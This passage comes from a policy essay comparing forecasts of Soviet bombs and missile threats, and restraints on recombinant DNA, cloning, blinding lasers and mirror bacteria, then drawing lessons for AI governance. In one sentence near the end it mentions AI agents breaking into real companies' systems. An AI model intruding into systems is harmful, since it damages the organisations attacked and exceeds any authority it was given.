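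The agreement on five years also hid disagreement about what the Soviets would have by then. Gordin points out that a forecaster might have meant a working reactor, a first test, a large stockpile or a bomber able to reach American cities. These milestones were far apart even for the United States. In January 1946 its military planners assumed they would have 196 atomic bombs available, but at the end of that year the country had about seven.

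### Whether the forecast decided who wanted control

In January 1946 Groves told Congress that the country needed either an enforceable world agreement outlawing atomic weapons or, with its allies, "exclusive supremacy". He did not expect the agreement, and his forecast that the monopoly might last until 1965 made supremacy look like a reasonable plan. Zaidi and Dafoe trace President Harry Truman's belief in a long monopoly directly to Groves.

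Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, wanted control of the bomb whichever forecast was right. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, Stimson (1945) estimated that the Soviets would have a bomb in four to twenty years, and argued that the date mattered much less than whether they were "willing and cooperative partners" when they got it. He proposed approaching Moscow directly and offering to stop making bombs if the Soviets and the British did the same. The Soviets tested their first bomb 13 days before his four-year minimum had passed.

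His successor, Patterson, agreed with him but gave the forecast more weight. In *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*, he used the same range and relied on its later end. He thought the United States should try to prevent an arms race while it was still ahead, because its monopoly would almost certainly be over within twenty years. That argument depends only on the longest the monopoly could last, which is much easier to forecast than the date it would end.

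Expecting a Soviet bomb soon did not always make people want an agreement, either. In September 1945, about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90% thought the country could not keep it for long. The Air Force's early date supported the case for a bigger Air Force. When the cabinet discussed Stimson's proposal on 21 September, Stimson said that "the secret will give itself away". Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, agreed, but Fred Vinson, the Treasury secretary, did not (notes in Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945)). The forecast seems to have strengthened people's existing views of the Soviet Union more often than it changed them.

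### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The United States did propose international control. In March 1946 a committee under Acheson endorsed a plan that the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had largely drafted. An international authority would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could help make a bomb, but countries could still have ordinary nuclear power stations. Truman gave the negotiations to Bernard Baruch, a financier. Baruch added "immediate and certain" punishment for violators and insisted that no country be able to veto it in the UN Security Council, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

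The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on who would give something up first. Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the Americans would keep their bombs until a later stage and could back out before then. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would destroy their bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect and settle how to check compliance afterwards. At the end of December, ten of the twelve members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan still needed the Security Council's approval, and the Soviet Union had a veto there.

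The American side had little reason to compromise. Many scientists expected the American monopoly on atomic weapons to be short, but most of the people who ran the negotiations did not. Baruch's team thought the United States would still dominate atomic weapons for decades if the talks failed. The United States also wanted the bomb to balance the much larger Soviet army in Europe.

A better forecast probably would not have saved the plan, because Stalin was unlikely to accept any version of it. He had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb (quoted in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*). Stalin also opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have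 given it a great deal of information about potential bombing targets.

The prospect of an early Soviet bomb made American scientists want a treaty, but it made Stalin less willing to sign one. In theory, the country that is behind in a race should welcome an equal agreement, but Baruch did not offer one, and Stalin thought he could catch up.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan faced too many obstacles for better policymaking alone to save it. The forecasting error still did harm, because the test surprised most American planners and the United States responded by developing the hydrogen bomb, which it first tested in 1952.

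### Fifteen years or five

Half a century later the dispute was about missiles. In November 1995 US intelligence agencies produced an estimate, the CIA's *Emerging Missile Threats to North America During the Next 15 Years*. They concluded that no country except the established nuclear powers would acquire a missile able to threaten Canada or the 48 contiguous states within that time. (This left out Alaska and Hawaii, which are closer to North Korea.)

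Many Republicans in Congress wanted to build a national defence against long-range missiles as soon as possible, and President Bill Clinton cited the estimate as a reason not to. The Heritage Foundation's *Flawed Intelligence Report No Guide for Missile Threat*, written before a vote on a missile defence bill, predicted that members would support the bill if they thought the threat was growing and oppose it if they thought it was remote.

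Congress asked for reviews. Its audit office (GAO, 1996) objected that the agencies had stated their main conclusion with complete certainty while acknowledging gaps in the evidence. A panel under Robert Gates, a former CIA director, also found faults but agreed that such a missile was unlikely before 2010. Congress then set up a commission under Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary. Republican leaders chose six of its nine members.

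The Rumsfeld Commission's *Report of the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat* (15 July 1998) concluded that North Korea and Iran could inflict major destruction on the United States "within about five years of a decision" to acquire the means, and Iraq within ten. It added that for several of those years the United States might not know that a country had made the decision.

The commission's five years began when a country decided to build a missile, not when the report was published. Suppose there was a 40% chance that North Korea had already decided to build one, and a 50% chance that it would succeed within five years if it had. The chance of a North Korean missile within five years would then be only 20%, leaving aside later decisions. The commission did not estimate the chance that any country had decided, so readers could not work out from its report how likely a missile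 was by 2003.

One of the commissioners, the physicist Richard Garwin, complained that people had misread its report. Garwin (1998) explained in *What we did* that the commission had judged what these countries could do if they gave their missile programmes high priority, full funding and foreign help, and had not predicted that they would do it. He thought the differences from the 1995 estimate were "more apparent than real", though he did think the agencies had been far too optimistic about how much warning they would get. The commissioners had taken no position on missile defence, and Garwin opposed the system the government was developing.

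Advocates of missile defence used the report anyway, and the point about warning gave them a respectable argument. The Clinton administration planned to decide in 2000 whether to deploy a system three years later. If a hostile country needed five years to build a missile and the United States noticed after three, only two years would remain for a deployment that took three. On those figures, a government that waited for evidence before deploying a defence would be too late.

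Garwin replied that a defence has to work, not just arrive in time. An attacker could hide a nuclear warhead inside a large balloon, or surround it with enough decoy balloons to exhaust the defender's interceptors. A missile carrying biological weapons could release dozens of small bombs early in its flight, which the planned system could not stop. He thought the threat of retaliation offered better protection. This disagreement was about engineering, and neither the five-year nor the 15-year forecast settled it.

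### From a failed satellite to the end of a treaty

On 31 August 1998, six weeks after the commission reported, North Korea launched a rocket over Japan. The rocket failed to put a small satellite into orbit, but it had a third stage that American intelligence had not known about, which seemed to confirm the commission's warning about surprises.

In their next major estimate, *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States* (1999), intelligence agencies projected that the United States would most likely face a North Korean intercontinental missile within 15 years. They now dated a threat from the first flight test of a missile, or even a satellite launcher, rather than from when a missile was ready for military use. This new definition accounted for part of the shift in their forecast, since it would have brought the date closer even if North Korea's capabilities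 had stayed the same. Thielmann (2003), in *Rumsfeld Reprise?*, also criticised the agencies for giving more prominence to what "could" happen than to what was likely.

In 1999 Congress passed the National Missile Defense Act, which made it US policy to deploy an effective defence against a limited missile attack "as soon as is technologically possible". The Senate had approved it by 97 votes to 3. President Clinton signed it but announced in September 2000 that he would leave the decision on deployment to his successor, because he lacked enough confidence in the technology. Two of the first three attempts to intercept a missile had failed.

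The Act conflicted with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union had promised not to defend their whole territory against long-range missiles. If each side remained vulnerable, neither could hope to strike first and escape retaliation, and neither had to build more missiles to overcome the other's defences. Either country could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, arguing that the treaty prevented the United States from developing protection against terrorists and hostile states. The treaty ended on 13 June 2002.

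Russia responded by abandoning START II, a treaty that Thielmann says would have verifiably halved the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. (Bush and Vladimir Putin had just signed a different agreement with lower limits on deployed warheads, but it had no inspections of its own.)

The commission's forecast was only one reason for the withdrawal. Republicans had wanted a national missile defence for years, and Bush had campaigned on it. Clinton had the same forecast and kept the treaty. But the forecast and the North Korean launch made missile defence much harder to oppose, and helped turn a partisan demand into one that almost every senator supported.

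### How the missile forecasts turned out

By 2003 the commission's five years had passed. Thielmann, who had worked on missile threats at the State Department, called its report "spectacularly wrong about its principal premise". No new missile power had tested a missile with even half the range of an intercontinental one. He concluded that the commission had misjudged these countries' intentions, their speed or both, and had raised a false alarm that diverted money from more serious dangers. He had some stake in this argument because his old bureau had been the only intelligence agency to dissent in public.

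Thielmann acknowledged that the forecast counted from a decision to build the missiles, but thought the report gave the impression that North Korea and Iran had already made that decision. He had good grounds for this, since the commissioners wrote that both countries were "even now" pursuing missiles that could threaten US territory. Garwin is right about what the report literally predicts, but an ordinary reader would probably take it as Thielmann did.

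Later events fit the slower forecasts better. North Korea had suspended long-range tests in 1999. It resumed them in July 2006 with a rocket that failed within a minute, put a satellite into orbit in December 2012, and tested its first intercontinental missile in July 2017. That was 19 years after the Rumsfeld report and nearly 22 years after the 1995 estimate, so the agencies' original 15-year forecast was correct. The 2012 satellite launch arguably made the 1999 estimate correct under the new definition, but no North Korean missile met the old one in time.

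These dates don't refute the commission's claim about capacity, because nobody outside North Korea knows when its leaders decided to build the missile or how hard they tried at first. This is a weakness of the forecast, since a prediction that counts years from a secret decision can alarm people for a long time without ever being proved wrong.

The dates are more useful for judging the withdrawal. The United States installed its first interceptors in Alaska in 2004, about two years after the treaty ended. If it had waited until North Korea's failed test in 2006 to give notice, it could still have had interceptors in place by about 2009, eight years before the first successful test. Supporters of withdrawal can reply that the treaty also restricted testing, so keeping it would have delayed development as well as deployment, and that nobody in 2001 could count on so much warning. But leaving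 was harder to reverse than staying, and the United States and Russia have not agreed new limits on missile defence since.

### What carries over to AI

Gordin himself makes the comparison with AGI. He notes that today's forecasters also face competing organisations with private information, though the secrecy is now corporate, and that they often don't make clear what they are forecasting. Groves's mistake is a reason for caution about company insiders' forecasts. He knew more secrets than anyone but made the least accurate forecast, because his secrets were about American advantages. An AI company's staff may likewise know a lot about their own next model but little about what a rival can do without the same resources.

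Groves expected a shortage of uranium to hold back the Soviets, much as some people expect export controls on AI chips to hold back China. The uranium shortage did slow the Soviets, and the chip shortage seems to be slowing Chinese companies. But Groves wrongly assumed that the uranium shortage would last and that nobody could manage with poorer ore. A forecast of China's progress that relies mainly on counting its known chips could be wrong in the same way.

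The 1999 change of definition has a parallel in AI forecasting, since the predicted date for AGI also depends on which milestone is used. The repeated prediction of "five years" is easier to guard against, because asking for a calendar year instead of a number of years makes it obvious when a forecaster keeps postponing the date.

But most forecasts of transformative AI are harder to make, because nobody has built a superintelligence and there is no earlier project to use as a guide. In 1945 the Americans knew that an atomic bomb would work, what it required and how long it had taken them, so they only had to estimate how long another country would need to copy it. The closest equivalent today is the gap between American and Chinese models, which researchers can measure because developers in both countries release many of their models. Superintelligence might also arrive without an event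 that everyone recognises. American aircraft picked up signs of the Soviet test within days, and satellites can detect a missile launch, but people could argue for years about whether a particular AI system counts as AGI.

In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe listed other differences that make AI harder to control by treaty. Private companies develop it, it is already valuable across the economy, and it would be harder for inspectors to monitor than nuclear materials. They also thought its dangers might seem subtle or fantastic, whereas the whole world had seen what happened to Hiroshima. That last difference has narrowed since AI agents began breaking into real companies' systems, though nothing AI has done is comparable to destroying a city.

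The two disputes also differ in which countries the rules would bind, and this difference matters most for AI. The Baruch Plan would have applied to the Soviet Union, the country whose bomb Americans feared, so people who expected that bomb soon had a reason to want the plan. The ABM Treaty bound the United States and Russia, but the new threat came from North Korea, which had never signed it. Expecting a North Korean missile soon therefore made the treaty look like a restriction on the country under threat.

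If people mainly fear that China will build superintelligence first, they see American safety rules much as Bush saw the ABM Treaty, and a shorter forecast makes them more eager to be rid of those rules. A shorter forecast makes people want the rules sooner if they mainly fear that an American company will lose control of its own system, because they think the rules would bind the company that poses the danger. Someone who fears both has a reason to prefer rules that bind American and Chinese companies alike, but the Baruch Plan shows how hard such rules are to negotiate.

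A domestic rule might survive an alarming forecast about a rival more easily if it included a way to adjust it. Clinton had tried to amend the ABM Treaty to allow a small defence against North Korea, but Russia refused, which left Bush to choose between keeping the treaty unchanged and ending it. A legislature can amend its own law without a rival's consent, so it could relax a particular limit if a foreign competitor came close, while keeping the duties to test models and report incidents.

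## Restraints agreed before a technology was in wide use

A long forecast horizon might make binding rules easier to pass. If a technology is decades away, few companies sell it and few careers depend on it, so a rule against it should meet less opposition. This is the hopeful side of the Collingridge dilemma. The Baruch Plan doesn't test this idea, because the United States already had the bomb it was offering to give up.

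Scientists and governments have restrained at least four technologies before they came into wide use: recombinant DNA, human cloning, blinding lasers and mirror bacteria. Mirror bacteria are the only one of these cases in which they acted while they still thought the danger was far off.

### The scientists who stopped their own experiments

Biologists at a conference in June 1973 realised that new methods would soon make it easy to join genetic material from different organisms, producing what is called recombinant DNA. They worried that a bacterium carrying, say, a gene from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. A committee led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg published an open letter on 26 July 1974 asking scientists everywhere to stop some of the work. The request covered experiments with animal tumour viruses and those that made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs,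 according to Time's *Doomsday*. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that the moratorium was "universally observed".

Any danger was immediate, because laboratories could have run these experiments that year. Biologists like Berg had the most to lose, but they were giving up months of work rather than a whole field. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume the experiments. The meeting has become a model of scientific self-government, but in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), the historian Luis Campos calls it "incredibly messy and human" and says the participants started drawing up guidelines only after lawyers mentioned liability.

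The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued its guidelines on recombinant DNA research in June 1976, three years after scientists first raised the alarm. The guidelines banned a few kinds of experiment and required stricter containment for riskier ones. Institutions that took NIH money had to comply or risk losing it, but companies followed the guidelines voluntarily.

Commercial interest appeared almost at once. Stanford filed for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, while the moratorium was still in force, and the biotechnology company Genentech opened in 1976. The next year members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on the research, several of which would have extended the rules to companies. Many scientists lobbied against the bills, and none passed. The experiments did no apparent harm. The NIH relaxed its guidelines in stages from the end of 1978, and by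 the early 1980s most experiments needed little or no special approval.

### Cloning people after Dolly

Scottish scientists announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Nobody knew how long it would take to clone a person, but many people feared it was only a few years away. Within a year a Chicago physicist, Richard Seed, said he would try. President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning on 4 March, less than two weeks after the news broke. In January 1998 California's ban on human cloning took effect, and 19 European countries signed a protocol against creating a human being genetically identical to another. The protocol came into force in 2001 and binds only the countries that have ratified it.

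Hardly anyone stood to lose from bans on cloning children. Few people wanted to do it, and Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, so even someone with no moral objection could oppose trying it on people. Proposals to ban the cloning of embryos for research met much more resistance, as scientists hoped this research would provide stem cells for treating disease. A US Senate bill that would also have restricted such research failed in February 1998, after biotechnology companies, scientists and patients' groups opposed it, and Congress has never outlawed human cloning.

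The same disagreement prevented a worldwide treaty. France and Germany proposed one in 2001, and almost every government agreed that nobody should clone a baby. But some would not sign unless the treaty also banned cloning for research, and in 2005 the UN settled for a nonbinding declaration.

Nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned human baby since, although Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018. The bans may be only part of the reason, because the method is unreliable and few people want to use it. The bans haven't loosened over time. California's began as a five-year moratorium, which the state made permanent in 2002.

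### Lasers and landmines at the same conference

Sweden and Switzerland called for a ban on blinding laser weapons in October 1986, according to a history of the ban by Stop Killer Robots (2014), a campaign against autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991. By the start of 1995 the weapons were much closer to use, but governments still had no rule against them. Inter Press Service listed eight countries researching them, including the United States, China and Russia. The American programmes included a portable laser that could burn out retinas from up to 3,000 feet away, according to an Army legal review described in Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*.

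Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) reported that a Chinese state company had exhibited a "laser disturber" at an arms fair in the Philippines that spring and had advertised injuring eyesight as one of the device's main uses. On 31 August the United States approved a contract for 50 prototypes of its own rifle-mounted laser weapon. On 13 October governments meeting in Vienna adopted a protocol against blinding laser weapons.

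They had therefore done little for nine years while the weapon was far off, then acted when it was "on the verge of large-scale production", as the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, put it. It helped that governments had already arranged the Vienna conference, mainly to deal with landmines. But the prospect of production also gave campaigners something definite to stop, and armies did not yet rely on the weapon.

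Armies also gave up little under the ban. The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) forbids countries to use or transfer lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, but not to build or own them. It also exempts blinding that is a side effect of a legitimate military laser, such as a range finder. The Pentagon cancelled its laser rifle in autumn 1995. The protocol came into force in July 1998, though the United States did not join until 2009. Armies do not seem to have used such weapons on any scale since, but some have adopted "dazzlers", lasers meant to blind people only temporarily.

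The conference could not finish its other main task, tightening the rules on landmines, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms control. Landmines were already killing and maiming thousands of people a year, but the nearness of that danger was not enough to produce tighter rules. Armies around the world already had stocks of landmines and plans that depended on them.

These interests delayed a ban only until December 1997, when 122 governments signed a separate treaty outlawing anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China did not join, so the treaty did not bind the countries with the largest arsenals. In 2025 five members that border Russia gave notice that they would leave.

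### Warnings about mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, but life uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody can build yet, would use the opposite forms. Immune systems and natural predators might therefore fail to recognise it, and it might spread unchecked through people, animals and plants.

In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless new evidence showed that they would be safe (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). A long technical report published with the paper made the same argument. The scientists thought the ability to create mirror bacteria was "at least a decade away", according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists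 Warn*. Two of them gave a range of 10 to 30 years in an article for Think Global Health. They also wrote that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped.

Some of the authors had given up their own projects. Several had received a $3 million grant from the US National Science Foundation in 2019 to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", as Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reported. They could still work on individual mirror molecules, which can't reproduce and might make longer-lasting drugs.

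Most of what followed has no legal force. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life after a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025. UNESCO recommended a global moratorium, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation said it would not fund work leading to a mirror microbe. MacKenzie, Black and Pal (2026), in *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards*, list several other responses, including a joint American and Chinese call for international safeguards. (It came from two non-governmental groups, not from the governments.)

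The United States adopted a rule with penalties on 20 July 2026, 19 months after the warning. The policy, by the United States Government (2026), bars federal funding for several kinds of dangerous biological research, and a footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms. Institutions that break the policy can lose their funding and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years. As in 1976, the rule applies to scientists through their grants. It only "strongly" encourages institutions without federal money to adopt similar controls, and another footnote says that stopping all such research would take a new law. No government had passed a law against research on mirror life by September, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy.

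Critics' main argument is that the date is so distant. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, told Scientific American that the warning was "like banning the transistor because you're worried about cybercrime 30 years down the road". Ting Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in China makes mirror-image molecules, thinks it is too soon for a broad moratorium on early research.

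Almost nobody defends building a mirror bacterium. The sharpest disagreement is about a step towards it that could soon be valuable, which is making mirror versions of ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins. Kate Adamala, one of the scientists who gave up work on mirror cells, would stop before anyone builds a mirror ribosome, because the remaining steps to a living cell would be fairly straightforward. Zhu wants to develop mirror ribosomes because they could make useful drugs more efficiently.

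### When a distant danger was ignored

The 2024 warning followed earlier ones. In 1992, after another team had made the first mirror-image protein, chemists at Purdue University pointed out that natural organisms would have no defence against mirror life that escaped from a laboratory. *Wired* raised a similar danger in 2010. Biologists did not take either warning seriously. The Stanford microbiologist David Relman told Ornes that the idea was "almost a solely theoretical argument 20 years ago".

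They then began working towards it. About 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia in 2019 to suggest ambitious projects for the National Science Foundation, and chose mirror bacteria as a leading candidate. "Everybody thought this was cool," said John Glass, who was there and later signed the warning. No immunologist or specialist in infectious disease attended.

In 1992 no laboratory had a grant for mirror biology to lose, but the lack of vested interests was not enough to produce a rule. By 2024 the United States, China and Germany had all funded work in the field, but progress had also made the danger easier to believe. In 2019 the charity Open Philanthropy had begun paying Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, to study biological risks, including this one. The scientists he consulted tried to prove him wrong and could not.

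Governments can be slow to act on a distant danger when powerful industries profit from its cause, as they were with climate change. In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers told him that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels might measurably change the climate by 2000. Governments did not agree on binding emissions limits until 1997, and the United States never ratified the agreement.

### What the comparison can show

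| | Recombinant DNA | Human cloning | Blinding lasers | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected time to the danger | None; the experiments were ready | Unknown, but perhaps a few years | Remote in 1986; months by 1995 | 10 to 30 years |
| Who stood to lose | The biologists who asked for the pause; later, companies | Very few people, unless the ban covered research | A few armies and manufacturers | A few laboratories |
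| From alarm to rule | 13 months to the moratorium; 3 years to the guidelines | Days to the US funding ban; 11 months to the European protocol | 9 years to the protocol; nearly 12 until it was in force | 19 months, or 34 years from the 1992 warning |
| Whom the rule bound | Institutions with NIH funding | Recipients of US federal funds; California; countries that ratified the protocol | Countries that ratified the protocol | Recipients of US federal funds |
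| What happened afterwards | Guidelines relaxed from the end of 1978 | No known human clone; California's ban became permanent | No known large-scale use; dazzlers remain legal | Known research has stopped; no legislation by September 2026 |

The table's four cases were all chosen because someone imposed a restraint, so they can't show how often early warnings succeed. Suppose governments had heeded 5 of 100 distant warnings and 5 of 20 near ones. A list of the resulting rules would contain five from each group, suggesting that the horizon made no difference, even though near warnings had succeeded five times as often. The Acronym Institute called the laser protocol only the second time in history that governments had prohibited a particularly heinous means of warfare in advance. If that is right, successes like these are rare.

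The cases aren't fully independent either. The scientists worried about mirror life knew the history of Asilomar and met there, and they may have stopped partly because Berg's generation had. It is also too early to call the restraint on mirror bacteria a success. Stopping is easy while nobody can make them, and the restraint will be tested if someone becomes able to.

Comparisons within each case are more informative, because they hold more of the circumstances constant. They favour the explanation based on vested interests. The same diplomats could ban blinding lasers but not agree on landmines. Governments that opposed cloning babies could not agree about cloning embryos, which researchers wanted to use. American biologists accepted a pause in 1974, then fought legislation three years later when the work had begun to pay. (They also had better evidence by then that it was safe, so money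 was not the only reason.)

Long lead times seem to have done very little by themselves to produce restraints. Governments moved fastest on cloning, which looked close, and finished the laser protocol when production was about to start. When mirror life seemed furthest away, scientists ignored its dangers and then applied for grants to create it. The best time to agree on a rule seems to be after people have begun to believe in a danger but before anyone earns much from the technology. That period can be short, as it was for recombinant DNA.

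For AI, a long forecast does not lengthen the period before companies depend on the technology. A laboratory could abandon mirror bacteria and still sell drugs made from mirror molecules. But AI companies already earn billions from general-purpose models, and each improvement that might bring superintelligence closer also makes their products better. They would have as much reason to oppose a limit on improving those models if superintelligence were thirty years away as if it were three. A rule would probably meet less resistance if it covered something no company yet depends on, such as AI that designs its own successors with no human involvement. Companies may soon depend on that too, because AI already does a growing share of the research at the leading ones.
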